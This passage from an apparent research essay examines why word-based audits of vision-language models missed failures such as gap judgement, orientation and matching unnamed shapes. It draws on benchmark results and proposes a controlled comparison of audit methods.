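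In *GenOlympiad*, a VLM judge agreed with people on 80 of 117 hard questions about pictures (68.4%) when it answered directly. Agreement rose to 107 questions (91.5%) when the VLM first marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines and a program then did the counting or measuring. But this method leaves out pictures in which the VLM can't locate the objects, which can happen when many objects overlap, so an audit of overlapping shapes could lose some of the pictures that matter most.

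None of these experiments tested a judge on questions about two circles. Shared mistakes about circles are also less likely now than in 2024, because Gemini 3 Pro and Seed2.0 Pro both score above 97% on BlindTest.

### Labels that lose the detail

An audit that collects many errors still has to summarise them. Jain and colleagues had a VLM list the skills that each question requires. A program then grouped similar skills, and a language model named each group. Errors on questions about narrow gaps could end up in a group called "adjacency relations". Someone who then tested the model on circles half a diameter apart might find few errors and conclude that it had no trouble with adjacency. This too is an inference, because Jain and colleagues did not study small gaps.

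Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that using captions restricts their search to failures "that can be explained in words", and that some failures may be hard even for people to describe. In one example, the classifier labelled a crayfish "chainlink fence". Wiles and colleagues found the reason obvious from the picture, but the automatic caption mentioned only that the crayfish was orange, faced the camera and had two antennae.

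A label can also be accurate but miss a more important cause. The same search found that the classifier was more likely to mistake a Persian cat for a snow leopard when the background was green, which it did 0.0032% of the time. It made the mistake five times as often (0.016%) when the cat was walking in snow, a description the search had not produced.

A useful label for the two circles would include a number, such as "gaps smaller than a tenth of the diameter". Such a label is easy to write only for someone who has measured the gaps.

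### Matching things with and without names

The best controlled evidence on whether VLMs depend on names comes from *VLMs Need Words*, released in April 2026. In each test, the model receives an image with one marked item and has to find the matching item among four in a second image, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers compared ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, with random squiggles. They also compared object parts that have common names, such as a bicycle pedal, with parts that don't, and celebrities the model recognised with computer-generated strangers. This table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B:

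| What the model matches | Answering directly | Reasoning in text first | Probe of internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Object parts with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unfamiliar faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

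Unlike a linear probe, this probe needs no training. It compares the model's internal vectors for the marked item with those for the four options and picks the closest. The reported figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they may be slightly too high. Even so, the model's vectors evidently contained information about the squiggles that the model did not use.

Reasoning in text made the model worse at matching squiggles, apparently because it invented descriptions of the squiggles and then relied on those descriptions. Finding the word closest to a model's internal vectors at each layer showed part of this process. In Gemma 3 12B, the closest word for a star changed from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star" across the layers. The closest word to one squiggle's vector was "legs".

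The table alone does not prove that names cause the difference, because stars and circles also look less alike than two squiggles do and are far more common in training data. The researchers therefore taught two smaller models invented names for the squiggles, without training them to match shapes across two images.

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
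| Random strings such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names such as "John" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns such as "cup" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

After this training, a model would reason that the marked shape was "a brick" and that option D was also a brick. Part of the gain may come from practice with the shapes, since the researchers do not report training a model on the same drawings without names. But practice alone can't easily explain why the choice of names mattered so much. It is also unclear why the two models benefited from different kinds of name.

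Names helped, but a model could learn to compare shapes without them. When the researchers trained the original models directly on 1,000 squiggle-matching problems with no names, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on new squiggles rose from 28.8% to 98.7%. It also improved on mazes, which were not in the training data, from 36.8% to 99.0% on the simplest and from 24.0% to 62.8% on the most complex.

These experiments show a limit of VLMs that answer questions about images, but they do not test human or machine auditors that look for weaknesses. We can only infer that a VLM that writes audit questions may well overlook details it has no names for. The experiments also do not directly explain the error about two circles, since "circle", "gap" and "overlap" are all common words.

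### Unproposed and indescribable failures

The main objection to blaming language is that most of the known failures are easy to describe. Anyone can ask whether two circles overlap or which way a dog faces. Some researchers started from such questions. The What'sUp photographs tested whether models could tell left from right in 2023, before *Eyes Wide Shut?*, and BlindTest's designers suspected from the start that shapes close together would be hard for models.

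Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wrote that the exact size and position of a shape are "typically not describable in natural language, even for humans". This is true of everyday speech, but an auditor who works with coordinates can describe both exactly in a sentence such as "Two circles 96 pixels wide have their centres 100.8 pixels apart, side by side."

Word-based audits missed these failures partly because of their aims and timing. The audits of 2022 mostly examined systems that can't answer questions, and most word-based audits of chat VLMs came after *Eyes Wide Shut?*, so they couldn't have been the first to report the failures it describes.

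The choice of images explains why audits missed the circle failures better than it explains why they missed the dog failures. Several of the later audits used COCO's everyday photographs, which rarely show two plain circles a few pixels apart but often show animals and vehicles facing left or right. The audits more likely missed errors about orientation because nobody proposed the question or because the auditor had the same fault. *ConMe*, for example, relied on GPT-4V to write both questions and answers. Orientation was GPT-4V's weakest point on CLIP-blind pairs, so it was unlikely to write reliable answers about it.

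The failures in MMVP and BlindTest seem to be weaknesses that few people thought to propose, rather than ones that nobody could describe. The squiggles are a mixed case because a single squiggle has no name, but we can still say that the model is bad at matching unfamiliar shapes. A failure would be harder to describe if the model erred on one family of squiggles but not on another that looked only slightly different. A person could collect examples of both families but might struggle to say how they differ.

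Published work can't show how common indescribable failures are, because researchers have to describe a failure to report it. MMVP filters them out even earlier, since each image pair needed a difference that someone could turn into a question. Their rarity in the literature may therefore partly reflect how researchers select and report failures.

### What a fair comparison would need

Asking a 2026 language model to list the weaknesses of VLMs would not show whether a language model would have proposed the same weaknesses in 2023. The papers about circles and dogs have been public for more than two years, so the model could repeat their findings from memory. The list would still be useful for checking a new VLM.

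A fair test could use failures that no paper has described. Researchers could train several copies of an open VLM, each with a different hidden defect. One copy might misjudge gaps below a certain size, another might confuse two directions, and a third might fail on one family of squiggles. Only some of the defects should have simple names. Two teams would then search for the defects, one starting from written hypotheses and the other from numerical comparisons between images.

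Several conditions would have to be the same for both teams:

- **Images.** Both need the same photographs and the same drawing program, so that neither depends on an image generator for exact shapes.
- **Effort.** Both need the same number of queries to the VLM and the same hours of human work, including time spent looking through image pairs.
- **Marking.** Coordinates or several people should decide which answers are right, because a VLM judge might share the defect.
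- **Reporting.** Each team should be free to submit a description, a set of examples or a program that produces failures. Requiring a short label would put the second team at a disadvantage.

The organisers would use each submission to make new images, then compare the error rates of the defective copy and the original VLM on them. They could then repeat the test with one condition changed, for instance by giving the team that starts from words an image generator instead of the drawing program. If that team found the small-gap defect only with the drawing program, its tools would be the reason it missed the defect without it. If it found the gaps but kept missing the squiggles, that would be much stronger evidence that language itself limits the search.
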